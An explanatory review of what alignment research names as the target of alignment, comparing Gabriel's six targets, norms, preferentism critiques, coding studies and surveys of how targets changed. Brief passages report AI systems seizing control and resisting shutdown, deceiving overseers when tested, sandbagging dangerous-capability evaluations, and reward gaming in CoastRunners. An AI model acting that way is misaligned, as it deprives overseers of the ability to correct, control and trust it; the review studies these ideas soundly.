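# What AI alignment papers say systems should be aligned to: evidence from reviews and coding studies

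## What an alignment target is and how papers are coded for it

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act as people want them to, or as they ought to. Some researchers write that a system should follow a user's instructions, others that it should satisfy human preferences, keep to social norms or act on human values. An alignment target is what a given researcher says a system should align to.

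Without a target, nobody can check whether a system is aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) therefore treats a system as aligned only relative to a specified target, and considers "human values" and "human intentions" too broad to serve as one. A small group of researchers has read large numbers of alignment papers and recorded which target each paper names and whether it defines that target. Their results depend on which targets they looked for and the rules they used to code the papers.

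### Six candidates and a carton of cigarettes

The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system might align with. Later authors often return to his list. The six are much easier to tell apart in a specific case than in the abstract.

Suppose a smoker asks an AI shopping assistant, which can buy things from her account, to reorder her cigarettes. Her last order was five cartons for a long trip, but she normally buys one a week. She tells friends that she would like to quit smoking.

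| Target | The assistant does what... | With the cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she tells it to do | It repeats the last order: five cartons. |
| Expressed intentions | she means by the instruction | It buys one carton of her usual brand. |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour shows that she prefers | It buys a carton every week and stops waiting for her to ask. |
| Informed preferences | she would want if rational and well informed | It buys nicotine patches, or the carton, depending on what she would then want. |
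| Interests | is objectively best for her | It holds the order back and helps her quit. |
| Values | it morally ought to do, by the standards of a person or a society | It places the order where people prize self-determination, and may refuse where they put health first. |

Gabriel works through the list in this order because each target fixes a fault in the one before. A system that follows instructions can take them too literally. His examples are King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for, and an AI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. Aligning to intentions avoids this problem, but a person can clearly intend something irrational, misinformed or harmful. The smoker does intend to buy cigarettes, so an assistant aligned to her intentions has no reason to hesitate.

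Revealed preferences help when a system has no instruction to follow, but Gabriel raises technical and moral objections to them. The technical objection is that many different goals fit the same behaviour. For example, a woman who orders a carton of cigarettes a week might love smoking, dread withdrawal, or be buying for her husband. The moral objection is that people choose things that harm them. Gabriel lists addiction among the causes, so the cigarette order is very close to the kind of case he describes.

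Informed preferences filter out such mistakes, but nobody can observe what the smoker would choose if she were fully informed, so the assistant has to rely on a theory about her. She might also still choose to smoke. Gabriel, following David Hume, points out that full information and sound means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including self-harm. Aligning to interests rules out self-harm, but it doesn't settle what is permissible (stealing may be in someone's interest) or how to trade one person's good against another's. Gabriel settles on values, but concedes that a system could in practice only align with people's beliefs about value, which leaves open which beliefs to use and who chooses them.

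Other papers distinguish the six targets less carefully. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* attributes only five to Gabriel, merging the two kinds of preference. *Position* (2024), a review of alignment between people and AI in both directions, names four (intentions, preferences, instructions and values) and adopts values. Its definition of values differs slightly from Gabriel's, because it refers to what *people* morally ought to do rather than what the *agent* morally ought to do. Whether a woman ought to smoke is a different question from whether an assistant ought to sell her cigarettes, and a reader who groups both definitions under "values" will miss this difference.

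### Norms, principles and the question of whom

Norms and values are two further candidates for an alignment target. A norm is a shared rule about what people in a group or role may, must or must not do. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) give disclosing one's sources as an example, and distinguish norms from values, such as equality, which hold across situations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for norms as the target and against preferentism, the view that preferences adequately represent human values and are what AI should align to. It proposes that a system should meet the standards that fit its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. For example, a system in a tobacconist's role might check a customer's age and then sell her a carton of cigarettes without lecturing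 her about smoking. It would do so because the role requires it, not because of what she wants or what is good for her.

A principle is a general standard, stated in words, for judging behaviour. Gabriel favours principles because they can combine the other targets. Mill's harm principle, for instance, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, so a system aligned to it would follow the user's wishes unless doing so harmed others. "Principle" is therefore an awkward code, because it may mean an alternative to the six targets or a rule for choosing among them. Gabriel himself switches between "values" and "principles" with little warning. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles do not determine how they apply to particular cases. If the smoker shares a small flat, for example, someone still has to judge whether her smoke counts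 as harm to another person.

Whom a system aligns to is a separate question from what it aligns to. In the cigarette example, the system could answer to the smoker, her flatmate, the shop or the legislature, and any target in the table could apply to each of them. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, find that instructions, intentions and preferences are three prominent answers among AI researchers to the question of what to align to. They observe that most technical discussion assumes one person and one system, and so leaves out how to serve many people at once. The usual formula doesn't answer either question. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that calling the problem "normative" acknowledges that values are central but doesn't provide a way to decide which ones should guide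 a system.

Reviewers who want a ready-made list of values often take it from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten of them from the needs of individual organisms, of social interaction and of group survival: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with values that share a motive next to each other and conflicting values opposite. One axis runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and hedonism shares elements of openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence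 for this structure from 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries added survey items they thought were missing, but no eleventh value emerged. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, later divided the circle into 19 values. The theory describes what people find important, including power and pleasure, and not what they ought to pursue. A system aligned to the smoker's values in this sense would need to know how she ranks hedonism against security. Gabriel's sixth target concerns what the assistant ought to do, so two reviews that each report a count for "values" may have counted different things.

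### How a coding study works

In social science, coding a text means attaching labels to it or to passages in it. Coding studies of alignment papers all follow roughly the same stages. The researchers search for candidate papers, select among them using inclusion criteria, write a codebook (the list of categories or questions that every reader applies), read and label the papers, and count or group the labels. A study that reports its search, inclusion criteria and method of analysis is a systematic review.

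Dönmez and Falenska describe these stages in unusual detail. They started with 37,260 entries from 2022 to August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, of which 34,135 had English abstracts. They kept the 1,089 that matched at least two of seven keywords: alignment, value, moral, feedback, reinforcement, preferences and sociotechnical. They then used software to sort those abstracts into topics and dropped the plainly unrelated topics, such as medical applications, which left 790 papers. Three annotators read every remaining title and abstract and judged 497 papers to be about alignment. The final set contains the 281 of those that had a social side and dealt only with text.

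The keyword search already determines much of the result. The researchers left "norm" off the keyword list because it brought in too many irrelevant papers. This was sensible, but it meant that a paper about norms could enter the set only if it contained two of the other keywords.

Using a codebook, annotators marked each of the 790 abstracts true or false on whether the paper concerned alignment and whether it had a social aspect. For the alignment target, they wrote their own labels, as many per paper as they needed, and used "underspecified" where the abstract gave no clear answer. The researchers then merged the resulting 25 labels, putting sexism, hate and offensiveness under toxicity.

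The true-or-false fields are codes fixed in advance, while the free labels are codes drawn from the texts. Fixed codes make papers easy to compare and counts easy to repeat, which suits content analysis, the sorting of texts into defined categories for counting. But coders cannot use them to identify anything the list leaves out. Someone working strictly from Gabriel's six would have to code norms as "values" or omit them. Codes drawn from the texts catch such cases. Thematic analysis usually uses these codes, with researchers labelling passages and grouping the labels into broader themes. However, the results depend more on who is reading, and each decision to merge labels requires another judgement.

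Many studies mix the two. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected papers by snowball sampling, following citations from a few starting papers. They discarded papers that used the term "value alignment" only in passing. Their codebook is a list of fixed questions, each with two possible positions and a "not applicable" option. The questions changed during the first round of reading. The researchers had assumed that papers on value alignment would engage with human values, and when few did, they added a question about whether a paper defines values. After noticing how many papers used language models as stand-ins for people, they added another about whether the authors had consulted people.

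How common a label is depends on whether papers or labels are counted. Dönmez and Falenska's annotators attached 351 labels to 281 papers, and used the most frequent label, "underspecified", 69 times, which is about a quarter of the papers or a fifth of the labels. Dönmez and Falenska use "alignment target" for the behaviour that a system should show, such as safety or the avoidance of toxic language, and call the thing it aligns to a "normative concept". The 69 papers are therefore ones whose abstracts leave the desired behaviour unclear, though an abstract can do that and still specify whether the system should follow preferences, norms or values. In practice the labels mix the two meanings, since the list includes "value" and "moral" as well as "humor" and "length".

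Before dividing up the work, the three annotators all labelled the same 100 papers and discussed their differences. They did this to raise inter-coder agreement, which is how often independent readers give the same paper the same code.

### Two definitions, coded

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) open *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field, by saying that alignment aims to make AI systems behave "in line with human intentions and values". A coder using Gabriel's six targets as the codebook would give that sentence two codes, expressed intentions and values. The two can conflict, as when a smoker intends to buy cigarettes but her society's values are against it, and the sentence has no rule for that case. If the codebook allows only one code per paper, the coder must choose which of the two targets to count the survey under.

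The rest of the paper by Ji and colleagues does not make the choice of code easier. They credit their definition to an earlier paper by Leike and colleagues, but the question they quote from it mentions only the user's intentions. They write that no universally accepted definition of alignment exists and that the consistent theme is human intentions. They then present the items on Gabriel's list, including revealed preferences, as kinds of intention, so their "intentions" category is much wider than his. One of their four objectives for aligned systems, ethicality, requires a system to uphold "human norms and values", which adds norms as a third code. They call the four objectives "principles", so a keyword count would record principles as well, although robustness and interpretability are properties of a system and not standards of the kind Gabriel meant. On the question of whom systems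 should be aligned with, they note that "human" can mean anyone from an individual to the whole of humanity.

The second definition comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to be more useful to the people who prompt it. Although its title refers to instructions, the paper defines alignment as acting in accordance with the user's intention. It divides this into explicit intentions, "such as following instructions", and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or harmful output. Explicit intentions are straightforward to code, but implicit ones are not, because a user who asks for a toxic joke doesn't secretly want a clean one. The implicit intentions in the paper look more like norms for assistants than intentions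 of the user. The paper also borrows the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives as an example of confusion about the goal of alignment, since "helpful" concerns usefulness and "harmless" concerns norms.

The training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), points to yet another target, the contractors' preferences. RLHF trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the model's outputs. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model to get the highest possible score from the reward model. The user's intention affects this training only through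 a contractor's guess at it, and the contractors could not see the context in which a customer had written a prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model is aligned with the stated preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not with broader human values. They include themselves because they wrote the contractors' instructions. Even this group had no single set of preferences to learn, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Later in the paper, referring to Gabriel's list, they say that they align to "the inferred user intention for simplicity". The stated target is therefore what the user intends, while the optimised target is what a contractor prefers, which changes both what the model is aligned to and whom.

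The target that RLHF optimises also doesn't fit neatly into a single code. Gabriel's third category covers preferences shown in behaviour, not expressed opinions, and a contractor's ranking is closer to an opinion given on request. Smart and colleagues nonetheless trace this kind of training to the economic theory of revealed preference. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports a third reading, in which contractors judge whether an answer is good *of its kind*, so RLHF aligns a model to standards for a context and not to any user's preferences. A coder working only from the title and abstract, as Dönmez and Falenska's annotators did, would see none of this and would most likely record "intentions".

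## Conceptual analyses of the word "alignment"

Some researchers distinguish meanings of "alignment" without counting how often each one occurs. They defend their distinctions by argument and illustrate them with examples they picked themselves. The coding studies depend on this work, because coders can only tell two meanings apart if someone has already defined the difference. The researchers also raise the question of which thing is supposed to be aligned, which Gabriel's list of targets leaves open.

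### Two questions and three ideals

*Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) concludes that anyone who talks about AI alignment has to say which properties they want and which object should have them. Gabriel's six targets concern only the properties. The object is usually called "the AI system", but researchers mean different things by that. Jha and colleagues describe three ideals, which the cigarette-buying assistant can again illustrate.

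| Ideal | What should be aligned | With what | The assistant fails if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on a task | The developers' intentions | it orders the wrong brand. |
| Social judiciousness | Systems in use, in their social setting | A moral or social standard from outside | it helps to keep a million people smoking. |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals that a very capable future system pursues | Goals that don't lead it to seize control from people | it pursues cigarette sales and stops people from switching it off. |

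Under the ideal of task reliability, a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the best possible output. This makes alignment almost the same as competence, so a chess program that plays badly would count as misaligned. Jha and colleagues place InstructGPT under this ideal.

A perfectly reliable system can still fail at social judiciousness. For example, a recommender system may maximise clicks exactly as its designers wished and feed addiction or polarisation in the process. The harm may come from biased training data, or from powerful people using a reliable system for bad ends.

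Takeover avoidance concerns future systems that might pursue their own goals and hide them until people can no longer interfere. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this context, around 2016.

Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals compete, so that work on one can set back another. Their main example is hallucination, in which a language model presents something false as fact, such as an invented citation. People who worry about misinformation and developers who want reliable answers both want models to hallucinate less. But a model that gets more facts right is also more competent, and people who fear an AI takeover worry about competence in the wrong system. A more accurate model may know more about its own situation, including whether someone is testing it, and could use that knowledge to deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. From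 this point of view, reducing hallucinations may be undesirable unless developers add specific countermeasures.

The inference from fewer false statements to more dangerous knowledge is weak. A model can hallucinate less by saying "I don't know" more often, which would do little to help it deceive anyone. Jha and colleagues leave to future research the question of how often interventions against hallucination also increase the abilities a model would need to scheme.

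Jha and colleagues have firmer evidence for a different conflict, in which training can make a model better at what its developers want but more prone to something they want to avoid. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, hallucinated more than its earlier model GPT-4.5 on a test called PersonQA. The paper uses them to show how better scores in mathematics can come with more hallucination, which is progress when judged by task performance but a step back when judged by avoiding harm.

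Jha and colleagues find it implausible that all three ideals are parts of one broad goal, because an intervention that serves one ideal and damages another can't serve a single ideal that unites them. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at once. The comparison is too strong, because ideals that sometimes conflict may still be parts of one goal. Chemotherapy can treat a cancer and damage the heart, yet doctors don't conclude that there are two incompatible concepts of health.

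Jha and colleagues have found no positive argument for a milder objection, that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They agree that some work serves more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance while barely reducing task reliability. They also point to a practical problem with using one word for all three. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the ideals, so an official who orders an alignment audit because they are worried about a system that copies itself could get a test for demographic bias.

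The number of ideals is partly a matter of choice. *The problem with the word alignment*, a 2024 essay by Grietzer inspired by Jha's unpublished writings, lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem". Three of them resemble the later ideals. The others are making AI reasoning intelligible, protecting human agency, and teaching AI agents a human utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is for people. Grietzer also describes the disagreement behind the hallucination example. Many mainstream researchers count progress on reliability as alignment work, while researchers worried about takeover dismiss it as capabilities research with a safety label. To settle this, both sides would have to say how they think reliability affects the risk of takeover.

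### Empty, or too full

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, doubt that the word has a definite meaning. They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau for a word with no fixed meaning that lets different groups support the same cause while each gives it its own meaning. They argue that "alignment with human values" works like this because hardly anyone objects to it and nobody has to say what it involves. They list many things that authors have put in its place, including standards, wants, motives, expectations, communication norms and the avoidance of suffering.

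Developers can't leave "alignment" vague when they collect training data. To steer a language model, they need people to rate or write answers, and those people need a question to respond to. Someone has to choose the question and someone has to interpret it, so deciding which values matter also becomes a decision about whose values matter. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers describe their datasets by whether they asked about quality in general (broad) or a named trait (specific), and whether they gave raters a definition (prescriptive) or left the interpretation to them (descriptive).

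| | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | Raters choose the best summary of a text, following detailed guidelines on what makes a summary good. | Visitors to a website compare two chatbots' answers and click on the better one. |
| **Specific** | Raters judge whether an answer is safe, using a definition based on Google's AI principles. | Raters judge whether an answer is harmless, by whatever they take "harmless" to mean. |

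The choice of definition determines how to interpret disagreement between raters. If two raters disagree about whether a joke is harmful, a prescriptive project treats this as an error to reduce, while a descriptive project treats it as information about how people differ. Kirk and colleagues found an early paper that does both on the same page. It calls the quality of a summary subjective, then discusses disagreement as noise that more ratings might average out. They don't recommend any one cell of the table, but they warn that the broad, descriptive approach can look more democratic than it is, since a few American crowdworkers or keen internet users may do all the rating.

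This framework shows what researchers asked raters to do, but it doesn't identify an alignment target. A rater who picks the "better" answer may be going by her own taste, by what she thinks most users want, or by what she thinks an assistant should say. Two datasets in the same cell could therefore differ in their target, with one training a model towards preferences and the other towards norms.

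LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, think the problem with "alignment" is that it has too many meanings at once. To the public and to policymakers, it suggests moral harmony between AI and human values. In technical work it usually means something much narrower, such as training on preference data. A company can benefit from the first impression and retreat to the narrower meaning when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues call this "strategic" because the effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive.

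If the word "alignment" is empty, a coder should find many papers that name no usable target. If it has several meanings, a paper may have a lofty target in its introduction and a narrow one in its method. The InstructGPT paper fits the second pattern, since it defines alignment by the user's intention but trains the model on contractors' preferences. Only a study of policymakers could show whether they actually take "alignment" to mean moral harmony.

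### Preferentism and its critics

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, concentrate on a single target and on the theory behind it. They break preferentism down into three assumptions:

1. Preferences adequately represent human values.
2. Human rationality consists in satisfying one's preferences as far as possible.
3. AI systems should align with the preferences of one or more people, so that they behave safely and according to our values.

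In the body of their paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recast these three assumptions as four theses, with separate theses for serving one person and serving many. They describe the theses as a cluster and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them, so a paper can be preferentist in part. Smart and colleagues, who scored influential alignment papers on the papers' theory of value, use the same three assumptions.

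Their main objection to the first assumption is that a preference contains too little information, because it ranks one option above another without giving the reason. If a woman prefers one chatbot answer to another, she may value its honesty, kindness or brevity. Without that information, a system will predict her preferences badly in a new situation.

A second difficulty is that people can't always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equally good. If she did consider them exactly equal, adding a small sum of money to one option would make her prefer it. A utility function can't represent her position, because it gives every option a number, and two numbers are either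 equal or one is higher.

The attempt to infer preferences from behaviour brings a further problem. Many AI researchers model human choice with a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

The probability that a person makes choice *c* rises with *E[U(c)]*, the value she can expect from it. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best option. The formula allows for random mistakes, but real people make systematic ones, such as fearing losses too much. It also gives the same probabilities for a woman who loves smoking and one who hates it but reliably picks what she likes least, because reversing the signs of both *U* and β cancels out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest avoiding such absurd readings by assuming that people make sensible use of limited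 time and attention.

They also reject the second assumption, arguing that a rational agent need not have a complete ranking. The usual argument for requiring one is that an agent without it can be exploited. Someone who can't rank A and B might swap A for B, then B for a slightly worse version of A, and end up with less than she had. But she can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. The theory also sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable to begin with, the same gap Gabriel found in informed preferences.

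On the third assumption, adding up preferences may answer the wrong question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, which is good evidence of what they would enjoy. But it is poor evidence of what the model ought to do, because nobody asked them about the rights of the people who wrote the stories.

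Their alternative, which the tobacconist example illustrated, is to align each system with the standards of its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which includes admitting uncertainty about what its user wants, leaving hard choices to her and refusing to help her hurt others. If the people affected can't agree on these standards, a system could follow the ones they would hypothetically accept, but someone would have to decide what those are.

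The best argument for aligning systems to preferences is that preferences are a practical proxy for values. Nobody can observe a person's values directly, but a company can ask thousands of people which of two answers is better. Critics who want systems to follow norms instead need much the same data, because a system has to learn norms from human judgements too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede most of this. They accept that a single score for each outcome can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They also interpret RLHF, as developers use it, as a way to teach models the standards of a role.

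This defence gives up the first assumption, since a proxy need not be an adequate representation, and it works only while the proxy stays close to what it stands for. Hard optimisation can make the two diverge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which training a model harder against a learned reward first improved its performance on a more trusted measure and then worsened it. Under this defence, a coder can't classify a paper as preferentist just because it describes training on preference data, since its authors may regard preferences as the target or only as evidence about something else, and the method can look the same in both cases.

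### Aligned for whom, and by when

LaCroix defines the alignment problem without naming a target. He starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee, who may not act in the principal's interest. In his version the principal is human and the agent is an AI system. A problem can arise whenever the system's objective differs from the principal's true objective or one side has information that the other lacks, so even a system with a perfect objective may go wrong if nobody can check what it is doing.

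He adds that there is usually more than one principal, so misalignment can arise from objectives, information or principals. Predictive policing involves all three. Its stated purpose is to reduce crime, but developers train the software to predict where crime will happen, using records of past arrests that mostly reflect where the police have been. The software sends more officers to areas that already had many, the officers make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The software may suit the police department that bought it and still be badly misaligned for the residents, who are affected most but can't inspect or correct the model.

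LaCroix concludes that alignment is always relative to a principal and always a matter of degree. His definition helps expose conflicts over whose interests count, but it does not specify whether a principal's "true objective" is an instruction, an intention or a value. A coder who adopted the definition would therefore still need Gabriel's list.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Gerrit Großmann, November 2026) argues that alignment is not well defined. One possible definition is based on consequences: a system is misaligned if it causes harm. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in the year 2000. Given what people knew and wanted at the time, that would have seemed aligned. If Transformers later caused severe harm, the same act would become misaligned, perhaps decades afterwards. On this definition, "misalignment"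 can explain any bad outcome, so it is useless as a diagnosis. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known beforehand.

The other way is to fix a target in advance. Großmann sees three obstacles to this: people disagree about what the target should be, their wishes are hard to discover, and the target shifts as norms change. He admits that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, so alignment can be well defined once someone names a target. A target can also change and still be well defined, just as drivers can obey the current speed limit even though limits change.

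In his more troubling case, a system changes the standard it is judged by. If years of contact with AI agents make people more willing to let machines act for them, a system that once overstepped its role may meet the new standard without having changed. Anyone defining alignment would then have to specify whose values count and as of what date.

### What a chosen example can prove

One clear case is enough to show that two meanings of "alignment" differ. The recommender system that maximises clicks does what its designers intended and still does harm, so it is aligned in one sense and misaligned in another. Showing that two meanings conflict requires evidence that the same change helps by one standard and hurts by the other. The OpenAI models come close to providing such evidence, but the effect of reducing hallucinations on the risk of takeover is still a prediction. Großmann nonetheless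 cites Jha and colleagues as having shown that improving one kind of alignment can worsen another, which makes their argument sound more like a measurement than it is.

The agreement among these authors is also weaker evidence than it looks because they did not all work independently. Jha's writings inspired Grietzer's essay, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thank both Jha and Bagiński for conversations that informed their paper. LaCroix wrote one of the other papers and co-wrote another.

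Jha and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they offer no numbers and reply that the concepts have to come first. A citation study can show that two groups of researchers rarely cite each other, but not whether their aims conflict. This is a fair defence of their method, but it doesn't support claims about how common a meaning is, which conceptual papers also make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the preferentist approach dominant and point to well-known methods such as RLHF. Jha and colleagues say that many papers define alignment only in passing, and quote a few of them. Both claims may well be true, but testing them requires a set of papers not chosen to illustrate them.

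## Surveys that trace how targets changed over time

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) describes alignment targets as moving over time from instructions to preferences to values. If this is right, a paper's date is a clue to its target, and counts of targets in older papers are a poor guide to what researchers want now.

Researchers could change the words they use for their target, the data they collect, or the objective (the score that training pushes a model to increase) without changing the other two. A lab that renamed its preference data "value data" but still asked contractors which of two answers is better would change only the words. If it had a second AI system compare the answers instead, the source of the data would change, but the model would still be trained to produce the answers that a rater is predicted to prefer.

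### Three stages without dates

Yao and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia sort research on large AI models into three levels. At the level of instructions, a model completes the tasks people give it correctly, in a narrow sense. At the level of preferences, it does so in a way people like. Yao and colleagues mainly mean generic preferences that show in behaviour, such as a preference for well-organised answers or a friendlier tone. At the level of values, the model applies a measure of what is good, bad and obligatory for humanity as a whole, which researchers usually write down as a set of principles. The shopping assistant from the earlier example would order the cigarettes at the first level, confirm the order clearly and politely at the second, and apply a principle about health or freedom of choice at the third.

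These levels do not match Gabriel's targets of the same names. There is no separate level for intentions, so InstructGPT falls under preferences, although its stated target is the user's intention.

For the instruction level, Yao and colleagues cite collections of tasks rewritten as instructions with correct answers. These grew from 61 tasks in Natural Instructions in 2021 to 1,991 in OPT-IML Bench in 2022. The preference level contains projects in which people wrote good answers or compared a model's answers, for example summaries or replies based on web pages. The value level is the most mixed, and includes the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", collections of everyday moral judgements such as Social Chemistry 101, and two theories from social science, Schwartz's theory of basic values and moral foundations theory. Moral foundations theory groups moral concerns under five headings,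 such as care and fairness.

Yao and colleagues arrange these papers but do not count them. They give no search method and no number of papers per year. They do list the instruction datasets in order of release, but that list covers only one level. Sorting some of their examples by date gives a different picture from the one in their title:

| Year | Instructions | Preferences | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
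| 2019 | | Language models trained on human comparisons | |
| 2020 | | Summaries trained on human comparisons | Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories, ETHICS |
| 2021 | Natural Instructions, P3 | WebGPT | "Helpful, honest and harmless" |
| 2022 | Super-NaturalInstructions, Self-Instruct | InstructGPT | Constitutional AI, Sparrow |
| 2023 | Alpaca | OpenAssistant | SELF-ALIGN |

The instruction datasets appeared last, although they should come first. Yao and colleagues explain that this kind of training relies on abilities that language models showed only with GPT-3, in 2020. By then, researchers were already training models on human comparisons and collecting moral judgements.

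The sequence would not hold even without the moral datasets of 2020, because preferences would still come before instructions. Those datasets could reasonably be excluded on the grounds that they were made for studying moral judgement and not for steering a general-purpose assistant. The table also doesn't show how much work was done at each level. Values may have grown from a small share of papers to a large one, but only a count by year would show that.

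The sequence makes more sense as a ranking. Yao and colleagues argue that each level fixes a fault in the one below. A model that only follows instructions may give curt or toxic answers. A model trained on preferences learns its raters' inconsistencies and may treat similar questions differently. Yao and colleagues conclude that values are the most promising target and suggest building on Schwartz's theory or moral foundations theory. Like Gabriel, they are arguing about what researchers should do next, and their argument could be sound even if the field had never moved in that order.

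### Ninety-five papers on learning from feedback

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews papers that use human feedback to steer language models. It is a better test of the history because it describes its search method. Hannah Rose Kirk also led *The Empty Signifier Problem*, and the two papers share several authors.

They searched the ACL Anthology and the computational linguistics section of the preprint server arXiv, up to 17 February 2023, for papers with at least two of their keywords in the title. The keywords included "value", "moral", "preferences", "instruction", "helpful" and "honest". After removing duplicates, they had 175 papers. Two of them read the abstracts and introductions and kept papers that sought to adapt AI systems to human preferences or values, dealt mainly with language, and reported empirical work. On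 a shared batch of 70 papers, the two readers agreed about inclusion 82% of the time. This screening left 57 papers, and they found 38 more by following up references, for a total of 95.

Kirk and colleagues then set aside 14 papers that evaluated models and nine that predicted people's preferences or values from social media data. The remaining 72 trained models or tried to align them. Of these, 22 used older kinds of model and 50 used large language models, a category Kirk and colleagues define broadly enough to include BERT and ELMo, both from 2018.

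Two authors coded every paper with an online form. The conceptual part of the codebook asked:

- whether the paper used the term "preferences", "values", a mix or something else;
- why its authors wanted feedback;
- which preferences or values they prioritised, and how they defined them;
- whether they drew on any theory;
- whether they treated the concepts as universal or as dependent on culture and context;
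- how much freedom raters had to interpret them.

Other parts covered who gave the feedback, how training used it, and whether the data was public. A yearly breakdown of the answers to the question about terms would be the most direct test of whether vocabulary changed. Kirk and colleagues do not publish a tally of those answers, and they report their conceptual findings in prose.

The 22 older papers, from 2014 to 2019, aimed to produce text that people would prefer, mostly in machine translation and dialogue. None sought alignment with human values. Some tried to preserve a writer's personality in translation, and others tried to tailor a chatbot's financial recommendations or a shopping service to the individual. But most assumed that people share the same stable preferences.

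This is the strongest evidence in either survey that targets changed, though the zero depends partly on how Kirk and colleagues sorted the papers. They divided them by type of model rather than date, so both groups contain papers from 2019. The newer group includes a 2019 paper by Dinan and colleagues that aimed to reduce offensive language, which the review treats as a form of value alignment. Kirk and colleagues set aside other early work on values, including a 2017 study that predicted people's values and ethics from social media and a 2019 study of moral choices encoded in text.

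The inclusion criteria also ruled out opinion papers and research on agents in games, so they excluded theoretical writing about alignment from those years, including the early work on AI takeover. The finding is therefore only that people who trained older language systems on feedback did not describe their aim as alignment with values.

The 50 newer papers have two broad kinds of motive. Some authors wanted models to produce text that is good for society. Their stated goals were often vague, such as less "immoral" or more "pro-social" text, but sometimes specific, such as less toxic language or better political balance. Others had practical aims, such as making answers coherent, engaging, factually correct or simply "high-quality", often without discussing whether people agree on what that means. Kirk and colleagues do not report how many papers had each motive. Their review therefore supports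 the claim that value goals appeared alongside practical ones, but gives no sign that value goals replaced practical ones.

It also shows why counting the words alone could mislead. Across the papers, "preferences" could mean usefulness for some purpose, a taste in style, or principles of behaviour. "Values" could mean socially acceptable behaviour, or a tendency to make decisions unlikely to cause harm. An author who switched from "preferences" to "values" might have changed targets or just used a grander word for the same one.

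### Why "helpful, honest and harmless" fits neither code

Askell and colleagues introduced this formula in 2021, and many later papers adopted it. It combines a practical goal, "helpful", with a norm, "harmless", and the two conflict when a model has to refuse a user's dangerous request.

"Honest" is harder to classify because honesty can be a checkable feature of a text, a moral demand on the speaker, or a matter of how the listener reacts. Kirk and colleagues point out that checking whether an answer gives references for its claims is fairly easy, but that people differ in how much more they trust an answer with references.

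For one well-known dataset, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to interpret helpfulness and harmlessness as they saw fit. The instructions named values, but the workers recorded which answer they preferred. As with InstructGPT, how a coder classifies the alignment target depends on whether they go by the stated goal or by the data.

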